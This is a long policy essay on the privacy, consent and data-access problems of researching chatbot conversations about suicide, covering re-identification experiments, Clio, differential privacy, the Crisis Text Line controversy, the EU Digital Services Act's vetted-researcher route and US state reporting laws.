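Removing more detail from conversations protects people better but leaves less to study. Hanson argues in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* that removing the 18 kinds of identifier listed in American health-privacy rules also removes context needed to train detection software. This is especially a problem in studying suicide, because a funeral, a lost job and the dates of both may be exactly the details a researcher needs.

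### Putting the names back

In 2006 the internet company AOL released the search histories of about 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters soon identified one woman from her searches. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Ko, Jeong and colleagues gave 40 of these histories to a language model with web access. The model named ten people whose identities the researchers could support with public evidence. The researchers had picked histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, so the one-in-four rate can't be generalized to all AOL users. But the model automated a task that had once taken reporters or specialists a lot of work.

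Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, had a language model write 822 invented interviews based on public facts about real people, then asked other models to name each person. The five best set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews. Wen and Li also masked the names of people, places and organizations in a sample of interviews whose subjects models could identify. At least one model still named the right person in 85.3% of them.

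The people in this test had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages, so they were easier to find than most chatbot users. Wen and Li found a much lower rate in 1,250 real, anonymized interviews about using AI at work, verifying 43 matches (3.4%). They had no list of true identities for those interviews, so a few of the 43 could be wrong and the models may have missed others. Even at 3.4%, a public release of crisis conversations from 100,000 people would allow 3,400 of them to be identified.

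An anonymous conversation can also become identifiable when it is matched to another conversation by the same person. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tried to match anonymous chats to earlier chats from known accounts. They correctly matched at least one chat for up to about 10% of WildChat users, at a threshold that also wrongly matched 10% of users who had no earlier account. That is a modest success rate with many errors, but the conversations were short (a median of 45 words) and the method had to pick the right person from hundreds. Rewriting the text to disguise its style made almost no difference. If someone asks for help with a résumé and later describes suicidal thoughts in an anonymous chat, matching the two chats could reveal their name.

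None of these experiments covers what may be the most likely case, in which a reader already knows the person. A sister who remembers the week of the funeral could recognize the person without a language model.

### Secure facilities and automated summaries

One way to reduce the risk is to have researchers analyze the conversations in a secure facility. Approved researchers log in to a computer system that the data's owner controls, and they cannot copy anything out. Staff check each table before releasing it and withhold any that describe too few people. This makes a leak much less likely, while researchers can still read whole conversations and catch a classifier's mistakes. A researcher could still recognize someone they know, so facilities also rely on training, contracts and penalties.

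Automated summaries protect privacy further because no person reads the conversations. The best-documented system is Clio, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 and now calls Anthropic Insights. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), a researcher writes a set of questions, such as what task the user is working on. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers the questions about each one, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar answers and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Claude then writes a short description of each remaining group, and another automated check looks for private information in it. The researcher receives only the descriptions and the counts.

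In a pilot that year, three outside research groups used the system, each with about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's staff also reviewed the descriptions by hand before sharing them. A team at Imperial College London then tried for two weeks to identify users from the results and failed. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered private medical facts from invented chats in their own copy of Clio. Anthropic considers their method possible against the real system but far too difficult to be worthwhile.

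Any such system has trouble hiding small numbers. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations reported as 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium". A reader can work out that the remaining conversation was "high", even though the system had hidden it. Exposing that one case would matter much more if the categories were levels of suicide risk in one town.

Dropping small groups also removes much of what suicide researchers are looking for. If one conversation in 2,000 described a suicide plan, a sample of 250,000 would contain 125 such conversations, enough for at most two groups of 50. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, which will protect users better but make rare subjects even harder to study.

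Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that errors are also hard to catch. Claude will answer almost any question about a conversation. If a researcher asked which sign of suicide risk each conversation contained and forgot to allow "none", Claude might report one in a chat about tax returns. Outside researchers could test their questions on WildChat first and read those conversations themselves, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results when applied to Claude users' conversations.

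Each study also draws a new random sample, so researchers can't follow a person from one month to the next. This protects users, but it rules out most of the research for which logs would be more informative than surveys.

### Adding noise to counts

Clio depends on language models to notice and remove private details. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead, by adding random noise to the numbers before anyone sees them. A procedure meets the standard if, for every possible published result,

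probability with your record included ≤ e^ε × probability with your record left out

and the same holds the other way round. Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is called the privacy budget. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. With ε = 0.04, including your record can change the chance of any result by only about 4%, so a reader learns almost nothing about whether you are in the data.

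*Urania* (2025) introduced a system of this kind for chatbot conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used it to study 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. The study's statistics used a total privacy budget of at most 0.04, and nobody looked at any of the prompts or images. The method suited the subject because millions of people make pictures and the researchers wanted broad patterns.

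A weekly count of people in crisis is a harder case. Suppose a company publishes the number of users flagged for suicidal planning, nationally and by county, with ε = 0.04 for each count. The standard method adds random noise to each count, with a typical size of 1/ε, or 25. In 95% of weeks, the noise will shift a given count by less than 75 in either direction.

| | True count | Published count, 95% of the time | Largest error in that range |
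| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole country | 200,000 | 199,925 to 200,075 | 0.04% |
| Small county | 5 | −70 to 80 | 1,500% |

The national figure is nearly exact. The county's figure would be negative in about two weeks out of five, and nobody could tell if the true count doubled from five to ten.

The company could choose a larger privacy budget, such as ε = 1. The noise would then usually be below 3, so the county would see a number between 2 and 8. But the same person might be in the count every week, and each release weakens their privacy further. To keep the total budget for the year at 1, the company would have to divide it across 52 weeks, and the noise in each weekly count could reach about 156. It could instead publish a single yearly count with little noise, but the county would learn nothing from it about the current week.

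For suicide research, the privacy guarantee should cover everything a person wrote. Tucker-Ray and colleagues describe theirs as protecting any individual conversation. If a guarantee covers one conversation at a time, someone with 40 conversations about suicide has an effective budget of 40 × 0.04, or 1.6, and the 4% becomes a factor of about five.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai

Even perfect anonymity wouldn't settle whether people agreed to the use of their words. For example, the helpline Crisis Text Line helped to create a for-profit company, Loris.ai, and gave it access to anonymized conversations. Loris used them to develop software that helps customer-service staff judge a customer's mood and write a suitable reply. Politico's report on the arrangement on January 28, 2022 drew a furious reaction.

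Crisis Text Line had a serious defense. It said it had removed all personally identifiable information and that Loris hadn't accessed any data since the beginning of 2020. The first automatic reply to every texter included a link to the terms of service, and the helpline told the BBC that all texters consented to them (BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*). Non-profit crisis services are also short of money, and the helpline owned part of Loris.

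In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, board member danah boyd (2022) gave another reason for voting in favor, which was that fewer people might need a crisis line if a company could train more people to listen with empathy. boyd now regretted the vote. Knowing that no one in a crisis would read the terms, boyd had never believed that they amounted to consent.

The privacy group EPIC said that commercial use of such messages crossed an ethical line, however well they were anonymized. Crisis Text Line had cited earlier praise from EPIC. The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company* reported EPIC's reply that the praise concerned data for academic research and that it had never discussed the Loris arrangement with the helpline. Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement on January 31, three days after the Politico story. It said in *An Update on Data Privacy,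 Our Community and Our Service* that it had asked Loris to delete the data, and it added a plain summary to its terms.

The helpline had an ethics committee of outside academics, which reviewed proposals from researchers. Eysenbach (2025) writes in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* that the committee's members were apparently not consulted about Loris. Eysenbach edits the journal that had published the committee's guidelines, and defends the guidelines as a good model for research. They may well be, but a chatbot company that sets up such a committee should have it review commercial uses as well, because it can't protect users from decisions it doesn't see.

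Eysenbach also notes that ethics boards routinely let researchers use de-identified data without asking each person. That practice makes sense if nobody can trace the data back to a person, but the re-identification experiments weaken the case for it, at least for full conversations. A company could ask users directly, in one sentence outside the terms of service, and let them change their minds later. Hanson points out that if the people most at risk refuse or withdraw, the data will leave out the people it is meant to help.

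### Minors, people in the story and the dead

American research rules normally require a parent's permission and the child's own agreement before a minor takes part in a study. Asking for permission to study suicidal conversations can do harm, because a letter sent only to the parents of teenagers flagged by a company's classifier would reveal that their child had been flagged. The company could instead ask the parents of all teenage users, but many would refuse, and some teenagers have given a false age. Ethics boards can waive parental permission when requiring it wouldn't protect the child, for instance in a study of abuse at home. The case for a waiver is strong when a teenager has told a chatbot about a violent father.

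Users also write about other people, who haven't consented to the research. Around 2000, a father in Virginia objected to a questionnaire that a university had sent his adult daughter for a twin study, because it asked about his health, including depression. Federal regulators faulted the university for not considering whether relatives were research subjects too. A chat log may contain far more about a relative than that questionnaire did. Asking everyone a user mentions for consent would be impossible, and would expose the user. Researchers can at least remove these people's names and avoid collecting facts about relatives that the study doesn't need.

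The dead have little legal protection in research, since the main American rules cover only living people. Relatives may have good reason to want a dead person's chatbot conversations. In 2018 Germany's highest civil court ruled that the parents of a 15-year-old girl could read her Facebook messages, which they hoped would show whether her death had been a suicide. The court held that her account passed to her heirs, as letters would.

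A chatbot log can contain things the user wanted to keep from their parents. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT things she had told none of her family, and because she has died, nobody can ask her who should read them. Relatives may also disagree about sharing a log, and a parent who agrees to a study may be the person it portrays most negatively. Companies could avoid some of these problems by asking users, while they are well, whether researchers or relatives may read their conversations after they die.

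### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A company may also keep conversations that a user has deleted. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, but in May 2025 magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered it to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order came in a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI by The New York Times and other publishers, who argued that some deleted chats might contain evidence, such as copies of news articles. OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users who had no part in the case, but a district judge upheld it in June.

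The duty to save new chats ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved the following month. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside. The parties then disputed how much the publishers could see. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations, and the district judge upheld that order too in January 2026.

The publishers suing OpenAI wanted evidence about journalism, but a random sample of 20 million conversations will include some from people in crisis. Pham and colleagues quote an earlier warning from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that a lawsuit could force the company to produce users' most sensitive chats. American researchers can obtain a certificate of confidentiality, which lets them refuse most legal demands for identifiable data. It would protect a copy of the conversations held in a university's secure facility,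 but not the company's original.

### Whether monitoring makes people hold back

If people expect someone to read what they write, or to call them about it, some will write less. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line’s Data Sharing* makes this argument by asking readers if they would keep texting a helpline that told them it used their messages commercially. The question is a good one, but it doesn't show how people actually behave.

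ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, launched in May 2026, is meant to limit the problem by leaving the choice to the user. An adult nominates another adult, who has a week to accept, and either person can end the arrangement at any time. If the automated system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. OpenAI aims to have its staff review each case within an hour. The alert gives only the general reason and doesn't quote the chat. A separate system for teenagers alerts parents.

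The feature should deter few people because anyone who dreads such an alert can choose not to sign up, but it will also miss those people. Users who do sign up could learn from the warning what not to write next time. OpenAI could test for this by inviting a randomly chosen group of users first, then comparing how often they and the users not yet invited mention suicidal thoughts. It has published no such comparison.

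Glasner and colleagues interviewed seven people who had used Sona, the mental-health chatbot whose clinicians contacted users after an alert. They mostly liked being contacted. One said it made them respect the app more, because they now knew someone was monitoring what they told it. Another was uncomfortable giving a relative's or friend's phone number to a stranger who had called without warning. Several wanted a clearer notice beforehand, and one suggested putting it on a separate page at sign-up.

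Many users also kept talking to Sona. In the first phase, clinicians tried and failed to reach 56 people. Of these, 48 had at least one more conversation with Sona, and 17 were still active a month later. But they may not have stayed honest with it, since someone can keep discussing work with a chatbot and never mention suicide to it again. The study had no comparison group of users who did not expect a call.

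Better evidence comes from studies that didn't involve chatbots. In Knorr and Ammerman's phone surveys, many people understated their suicidal thoughts, most often to avoid a call from the researchers. In a 1997 trial by Carol Ford and colleagues, 562 high-school students listened to a recording of a doctor's visit and imagined being the patient. Of those who heard the doctor promise confidentiality, 46.5% said they would be willing to discuss sensitive matters, including their mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard no mention of it. When the promise was unlimited, 72% said they would return for another visit, compared with 62% when the doctor stated exceptions.

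Ford's trial found a moderate deterrent effect on disclosure. Nobody knows how large the effect is among chatbot users, many of whom have never thought about who might read their messages. A news story could suddenly make them think about it. If a fifth of the people who disclose suicidal thoughts stopped doing so, the weekly count would fall by a fifth, and an official who trusted the count would mistake the drop for an improvement.

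Research that only publishes totals shouldn't, in principle, make users fear that what they say will lead to a phone call. But users may not distinguish research from monitoring, particularly if the same company does both. A company that wants users to be candid should explain separately what triggers an alert and what researchers receive.

### When a researcher has to act

American rules require researchers to monitor participants' safety where appropriate, but they don't specify how to respond to a suicidal message. Ethics boards usually expect a written plan from any study likely to find such messages. The plan's requirements should depend mainly on how recent the message is and whether anyone can find the person who wrote it.

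A researcher who collects messages daily and has participants' phone numbers must act on a message that describes a plan for suicide that night. Someone reading the WildChat dataset can do nothing about an anonymous message from 2023. Researchers who work on a company's recent logs without knowing who the users are can't contact them, but the company often can, so their agreement with the company should name a person who receives urgent reports at any hour and say how soon that person must respond. Participants should also be told how urgent messages will be handled before they write anything, even if this makes some of them less open.

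Responding properly to signs of risk takes a lot of staff. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week, as OpenAI estimates, a live study of 100,000 accounts would find about 150 people every week. The study team would reach about 64 of them at the rate Sona's clinicians achieved in their second phase. The team would also need weekend cover, because 8 of Sona's 50 conversation alerts came in at weekends, when its clinicians were off duty. Some calls would lead to a police visit that the person didn't want or need.

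Researchers have good reason to study only old or aggregated data wherever such data are enough to answer their question. If they see conversations only after six months, they will be too late to intervene when a user describes a plan for that night. No one gets an unexpected call because of the study, so users have one less reason to hold back. But old data may come from a chatbot the company has since replaced, and aggregated data can't show how one person's crisis developed.

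Giving researchers the logs only after a delay can also look like a way to avoid responsibility. That objection would be strong if nobody else were monitoring the conversations, so a company should share delayed logs only if it already has a working system for responding to people in danger. Even with a six-month delay, researchers would have the logs before the final American death figures came out.

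## Who controls the data and how researchers can get it

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and a few other companies hold nearly all the conversations that could show how people talk to chatbots about suicide. Outside researchers can use public collections such as WildChat, histories that users donate, and excerpts made public in lawsuits. For anything else, they depend on what companies choose to share or are legally required to share. European Union law has data-access rules that should apply to ChatGPT from January 2027.

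### Grants without data

OpenAI pays for some outside research. In December 2025 it offered up to $2 million in total for studies of AI and mental health (*Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health*, 2025). It received more than 1,000 applications. By late January it had notified the successful applicants, but it didn't name them or give their number in its public update. If the average grant were $100,000, the money would cover 20 projects, or about 2% of the applications.

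OpenAI wanted projects that would produce datasets, tests and scoring guides, or findings such as which mental health slang its classifiers might miss. In describing these projects, it didn't mention giving grantees ChatGPT conversations or usage figures.

Grants can't replace data, because a grantee without logs can't check the 0.15% estimate or find out what happened to the users behind it. Paying 100,000 people to donate their logs for five years would cost about five times as much as the whole program, so donations wouldn't solve the problem on this budget. Grants can still pay for useful work that needs no logs, such as a study of how teenagers in one country hint at suicidal thoughts. That study could make a classifier more sensitive, but only the company could measure the improvement on real conversations.

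Boutopoulou (2026) argues in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that when a social media company introduces new protections for teenagers, someone outside the company should be able to establish whether they work, which largely depends on access to data. The same applies to OpenAI's reports that its updates have made ChatGPT's replies safer. In The New York Times in October 2025, Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, made the more modest request that the company report its mental-health percentages regularly. He noted that it had published them without figures from earlier months for comparison.

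### Why companies hold data back

Privacy is the companies' best reason for withholding full conversations. People didn't expect researchers to read what they wrote, and removing their names doesn't reliably hide their identities. But privacy is a poor reason for withholding national totals or error rates. OpenAI published the 0.15% figure without exposing anyone, and could do the same with the sensitivity and positive predictive value of the system that produced it.

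Lawsuits give companies another reason to be cautious about sharing data. OpenAI faces dozens of suits over deaths and other harms, and plaintiffs could quote any study showing that its chatbot often responded badly to suicidal users. Its lawyers might also worry that a court could more easily order the company to hand over a dataset already prepared for researchers. These risks to the company are real, but the public needs a study more if the results are bad.

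Social media companies made similar arguments when the EU was writing its access rules. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarizes a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, who said that platforms had called their data too sensitive to trust researchers with, while regularly selling it to customers. It is harder to make that charge of hypocrisy about private chatbot conversations. The concern about careless researchers also has some basis, because the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used data from an academic's personality-quiz app on Facebook.

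Some companies share data voluntarily. OpenAI worked with researchers at the MIT Media Lab on a 2025 study that used software to look for emotional content in more than three million ChatGPT conversations. Anthropic let three outside groups study summaries of conversations with Claude. In such arrangements, the company decides who gets access and can withdraw it.

Researchers may also be unable to tell whether the data a company voluntarily shares are complete. In 2021 Facebook apologized to academics for giving them a dataset that left out about half of its American users. An Italian researcher had found the error by comparing the dataset with a report Facebook published separately. No such second source exists for suicidal conversations with ChatGPT.

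### How ChatGPT came under the EU's rules

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is an EU law that puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and try to reduce the serious risks their services pose to society, which the law calls systemic risks. Article 40 also requires them to give data to researchers who study those risks.

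On August 31, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

The designation announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, gives OpenAI four months from notification to meet the extra duties, "i.e. by January 2027". News reports disagree about when those duties begin. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, PPC Land the end of December, and PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU* the end of January. The November date can't be right, because it is only three months after the designation.

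Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. The first covers publicly visible data, such as public posts, and is nearly useless for studying private conversations. The second, under Article 40(4), covers data that only the company holds. It is open only to vetted researchers, whom a national regulator has approved to request specific data for a specific project.

### Whether the rules cover the chat itself

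Most conversations about suicide don't involve a web search, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT's designation as a search engine covers them. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, follows a Politico report in interpreting the designation to mean that the DSA covers ChatGPT when it retrieves information from the web, but perhaps not when it responds without searching. OpenAI's statement to PYMNTS fits this narrow interpretation, because it calls the designated service "ChatGPT search".

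Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the 159.1 million are users of the search function, only part of ChatGPT's EU audience. They also point to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network, not its messaging. The Commission similarly based WhatsApp's designation on the users of Channels, a feature for public broadcasts.

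Those precedents are weaker than they seem because someone confiding in ChatGPT is exchanging messages with the company's own product, while private messages on Snapchat and WhatsApp pass between people. The DSA generally excludes person-to-person messaging from its rules for platforms.

The Commission's wording favors a broader reading. Its announcement designates ChatGPT without mentioning a separate search product, and describes it as a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts, "including by searching the web". The Commission also claims the power to investigate the functions behind the service and "any related system". Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is such a system, since OpenAI must assess risks from its service and related systems. The law lists harm to users' mental well-being among those risks, and an assessment that ignored ordinary conversations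 would miss most of that harm.

The January 2026 paper *Between Search and Platform* had already proposed treating ChatGPT as a hybrid of a search engine and a platform. The legal scholar Tobias Mast considers the Commission's choice defensible but expects its effects to depend on how the Commission applies it (*Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, 2026). The Commission's text seems to support the broader reading better, but OpenAI has good reason to contest that reading, and a court may have to decide.

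The narrow reading would also produce bad data. Whether ChatGPT searches the web often depends on the model rather than the user. If OpenAI had to count only conversations that included a search, a new model that searched for crisis lines more often would raise the count of suicidal conversations even if users wrote the same things as before.

### How a vetted researcher applies

Researchers apply through an online portal to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator that handles the DSA in each EU country. The coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base makes the decision. Researchers can apply to it directly or through the coordinator in their university's country, which forwards the application with an initial opinion. OpenAI's EU base is in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides on applications for ChatGPT data.

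Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must be able to keep the data secure and must show that they need the data and time period they request. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or measures to reduce them, and the results must be free to read. Researchers from outside the EU can also apply, according to Bruns, but an American team would still have to study risks in the EU.

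*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure. The coordinator has 80 working days, or longer if it explains why, to refuse with reasons or to send the company a "reasoned request", a formal demand for the data. The request sets the dates and conditions of access, and the coordinator publishes a summary so that other researchers can see what others have already requested.

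The safeguards depend on how sensitive the data are. Applicants must identify the privacy and security risks and explain how they will limit them. If they want personal data, they also need a legal basis under EU privacy law. The coordinator can require them to work in a secure facility, where each researcher has a separate login and the operator records who used the data. The operator must also provide enough computing power for the project, so a company can't grant access and then make the analysis impossible.

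A company can ask for changes to a data request on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would create serious weaknesses in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. Fear of lawsuits isn't one of the grounds. Commercial interests don't automatically justify a refusal, though they can justify stricter conditions. According to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a company that thinks the researcher has no right to any data may have to go to an Irish court quickly.

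### The first decisions

The procedure opened in late October 2025. By May 19, 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications, mostly for social media data (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). A Commission official said at the time that nobody had obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In mid-September, Bruns reported from Weller's talk that coordinators had still not approved any applications, and no approval appears to have been announced since.

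In *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), Goanta and Iamnitchi describe having a request refused. On the day the portal opened, they applied through the Dutch coordinator for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania. The Irish coordinator rejected the application on February 19, 2026, for failing five of the seven conditions. It found that they had not proved they worked at their universities, because their documents were not in a language it accepts, and that they had not justified the data and time periods they requested.

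Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They prepared the application like a grant proposal and now advise treating it as a legal filing by the whole university, involving its lawyers and data-protection staff from the start. This advice is sensible but favors large universities. According to PPC Land, six of the eight applications that Germany's coordinator had received by the end of 2025 were withdrawn.

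Another early applicant was the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that it is already using vetted access to study Google's AI-written search summaries, but AlgorithmWatch describes only a request. It asked for figures on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many read just the summary. If a coordinator approves the request, it will set a useful precedent for suicide researchers, because it covers what a search engine's users do, in counts that needn't identify anyone.

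The Commission has enforced the other route, which covers public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the DSA. These included delaying researchers' applications, setting tight quotas and blocking researchers from collecting public posts automatically, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. The duty to share public data had applied since 2023, so if OpenAI refused a valid request and the Commission moved at the same speed, researchers could wait more than two years for a penalty, and longer for the data.

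### A request for weekly counts

Suppose a team at a Dutch university wants to know how many ChatGPT users in each EU country write about suicide each week. Data for 27 countries over 104 weeks would fit in a table of 2,808 rows, one per country per week. Each row could give the number of active users, how many were flagged for suicidal ideation and how many for planning or intent.

The team's first problem is the purpose of the study. Vetted access is for research on risks that come from the service or its use, and a count of suicidal users may reflect only distress that people already had when they opened ChatGPT. An application to use ChatGPT data to measure suicide risk in Europe could therefore fail. The team would do better to study whether OpenAI's safeguards reach people at risk. Along with the counts, it could request the share of flagged users who saw crisis resources and the dates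 of model updates. *FAQs* (2025), from the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, confirms that researchers can use the data to assess whether a company's protective measures are adequate.

Privacy should be a small obstacle at this level of detail. If people in Malta use ChatGPT as much as other Europeans, the country has about 200,000 users, and 0.15% of them is about 300 people a week, too many for the count to identify anyone. Weekly counts for Maltese teenagers might be closer to a dozen, so the coordinator could reasonably ask the team to merge small countries or use months instead of weeks.

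OpenAI would most likely object that the table doesn't exist. The company has estimated a weekly percentage at least once, and court filings in the Raine case suggest that its system scores individual messages, so it probably has most of the data needed to build the table. But the "non-existence of the requested data" is a possible justification under the regulation, which doesn't specify how much work a company must do to turn stored records into a new table. The team could improve its chances by asking for the flags as OpenAI stores them and counting them itself in a secure facility.

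Counts for past weeks would be harder to reconstruct. OpenAI could run its current classifier over old conversations, so that changes in the classifier wouldn't create false trends. But it normally erases chats that users delete, and people may be especially likely to delete a conversation about suicide. The count for a week in 2025 would then be too low compared with last week's, and suicidal talk would seem to be rising.

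The team would also need to know how often the classifier is wrong. OpenAI could object that details of its thresholds are confidential, or that disclosing them would help people evade its safeguards. The coordinator might then let the team see them only in a secure facility. Companies must provide documentation such as codebooks and changelogs, which would help the team tell a real rise from one caused by a software update.

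To check the classifier independently, clinicians would have to read a sample of conversations. The team would then be requesting some of the most sensitive personal data a company holds, not just totals, and would face a much higher burden of proof. It could start with the table of totals and apply for the sample later, but until then it would have to rely on OpenAI's own figures for the classifier's accuracy.

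If OpenAI used every available step, the time limits would add up as follows. The DSA sets the two 15-day limits, and the delegated regulation sets the others.

| Step | Time limit |
| --- | --- |
| Irish coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days |
| OpenAI asks for changes | 15 days |
| Coordinator decides on the changes | 15 days |
| OpenAI asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides choose a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
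| Mediation ends | 40 working days |

The total is nearly eight months, so an application filed in early January 2027 could take until September. The coordinator could shorten this by declining mediation, which is voluntary and would have to be paid for by OpenAI. Judging by the first year, the process is more likely to be delayed than shortened. Bruns describes several rounds of questions before a coordinator considers approval, and a dispute over whether the designation covers ordinary conversations could also lead to a court case.

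### The United Kingdom and the United States

Britain has no working equivalent of Article 40. A 2025 law, the Data (Use and Access) Act, lets the government make rules requiring online services to give researchers information about online safety. In September 2026 an expert taskforce published its final report on how access could work, and found that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). The taskforce covered social media, so even if the government adopts its proposals, it would have to decide separately whether to include chatbot conversations.

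In the United States, senators from both parties proposed the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2021. The National Science Foundation, a federal research funder, would have reviewed researchers' proposals, and companies would have had to supply data for the approved ones. Congress hasn't passed the bill, which was written with social media in mind. Some states now require chatbot companies to report to officials, but those reports don't give researchers data they can analyze themselves. An American team could therefore gain a legal right to request ChatGPT data about users in Ireland before it gains one for users in the United States.

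## What governments could and could not decide from the data

American states will receive some figures from chatbot companies before researchers there gain any right to request them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires anyone who runs a companion chatbot platform in the state to report each year to the public health department's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting on July 1, 2027.

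Each report must give how many times the operator referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. It must also describe the operator's protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation by users, and for preventing chatbot responses about suicidal ideation or actions. The report can't contain identifiers or personal information about users. The law limits it to "only the information listed", so a company willing to disclose how many users it has would need to publish that number separately. The office will post data from the reports online.

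The law doesn't specify whether companies should count only referrals to Californians. About one American in nine lives in California, so a company that counts referrals nationwide could report about nine times as many as a company that counts only those in the state.

According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required counts of how often operators detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot brought the subject up itself. It would also have required regular audits by an independent third party. The final law has none of these requirements.

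### Other states and a federal inquiry

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted 12 states with companion chatbot laws by June 2026, all requiring operators to refer suicidal users to crisis services. Most laws of this kind also require some public or official reporting, according to Hanson, but they don't all require operators to count the same thing.

Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires operators to post their referral count and protocol on a public website by December 31 each year. The count covers the previous calendar year, so the first report, due by the end of 2027, will cover 2026, before the law took effect. Washington's law also requires operators to publish a yearly count, but it requires their protocols to cover eating disorders as well as suicidal ideation and self-harm.

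The states also define companion chatbots differently. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) explains that the California and Washington definitions depend on what a chatbot can do and may include general-purpose ones. Oregon's definition covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship, partly by asking unprompted questions about emotional topics. ChatGPT could therefore fall under the California and Washington laws but not Oregon's.

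Colorado may get the most useful figures. Its law lets the attorney general require any extra metrics needed to judge whether a company's safeguards work. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law published draft rules, the *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*. These would require an operator to report its total number of conversations alongside its referrals, and the share of referrals that went to users who really had expressed suicidal ideation or shown a risk of self-harm (the referrals' positive predictive value). The department could also demand the underlying records, which the operator would have to produce within 30 days.

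The draft sets a deadline of July 1, 2027 for a report on the whole of 2027, which will be only half over by then. It also requires operators to check their referrals with an "evidence-based method", such as PHQ-9 item 9 or the Columbia scale. Both were designed for questioning a person, so a company with only a transcript would have to adapt them. The choice between them matters because item 9 flagged four times as many patients as the Columbia scale in the clinic study that compared them. The final rules may differ from the draft, since the public could comment until at least October 26, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

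In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they measure and monitor chatbots' negative effects on children and teenagers. The commission can use this power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such a study can produce far more detail than a yearly count, but it is slow. A similar study of social media and video companies began in December 2020 and led to a report in September 2024.

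### A referral count that doubles

If a company reports 100,000 crisis referrals one year and 200,000 the next, health officials can't conclude from those totals alone that twice as many people are suicidal, because referrals could double for several other reasons.

In this invented example, users have 100 million conversations in the first year and express suicidal thoughts in 100,000 of them. The classifier catches half of those and also wrongly flags 50,000 others. Each flagged conversation produces one referral. The table shows four changes that would each double the number of referrals.

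| | Total conversations | Conversations with suicidal thoughts | Referrals per 1,000 conversations | Referrals that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year | 100 million | 100,000 | 1 | 50% |
| More users | 200 million | 200,000 | 1 | 50% |
| More sensitive classifier | 100 million | 100,000 | 2 | 40% |
| Wider definition | 100 million | 100,000 | 2 | 50% |
| More distress | 100 million | 300,000 | 2 | 75% |

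In the second row, the company has twice as much traffic. In the third, it has lowered the classifier's threshold, which raises sensitivity from 50% to 80% but also increases false positives to 120,000. In the fourth, it has started referring people who mention eating disorders, which adds 100,000 referrals, half of them correct under the new definition.

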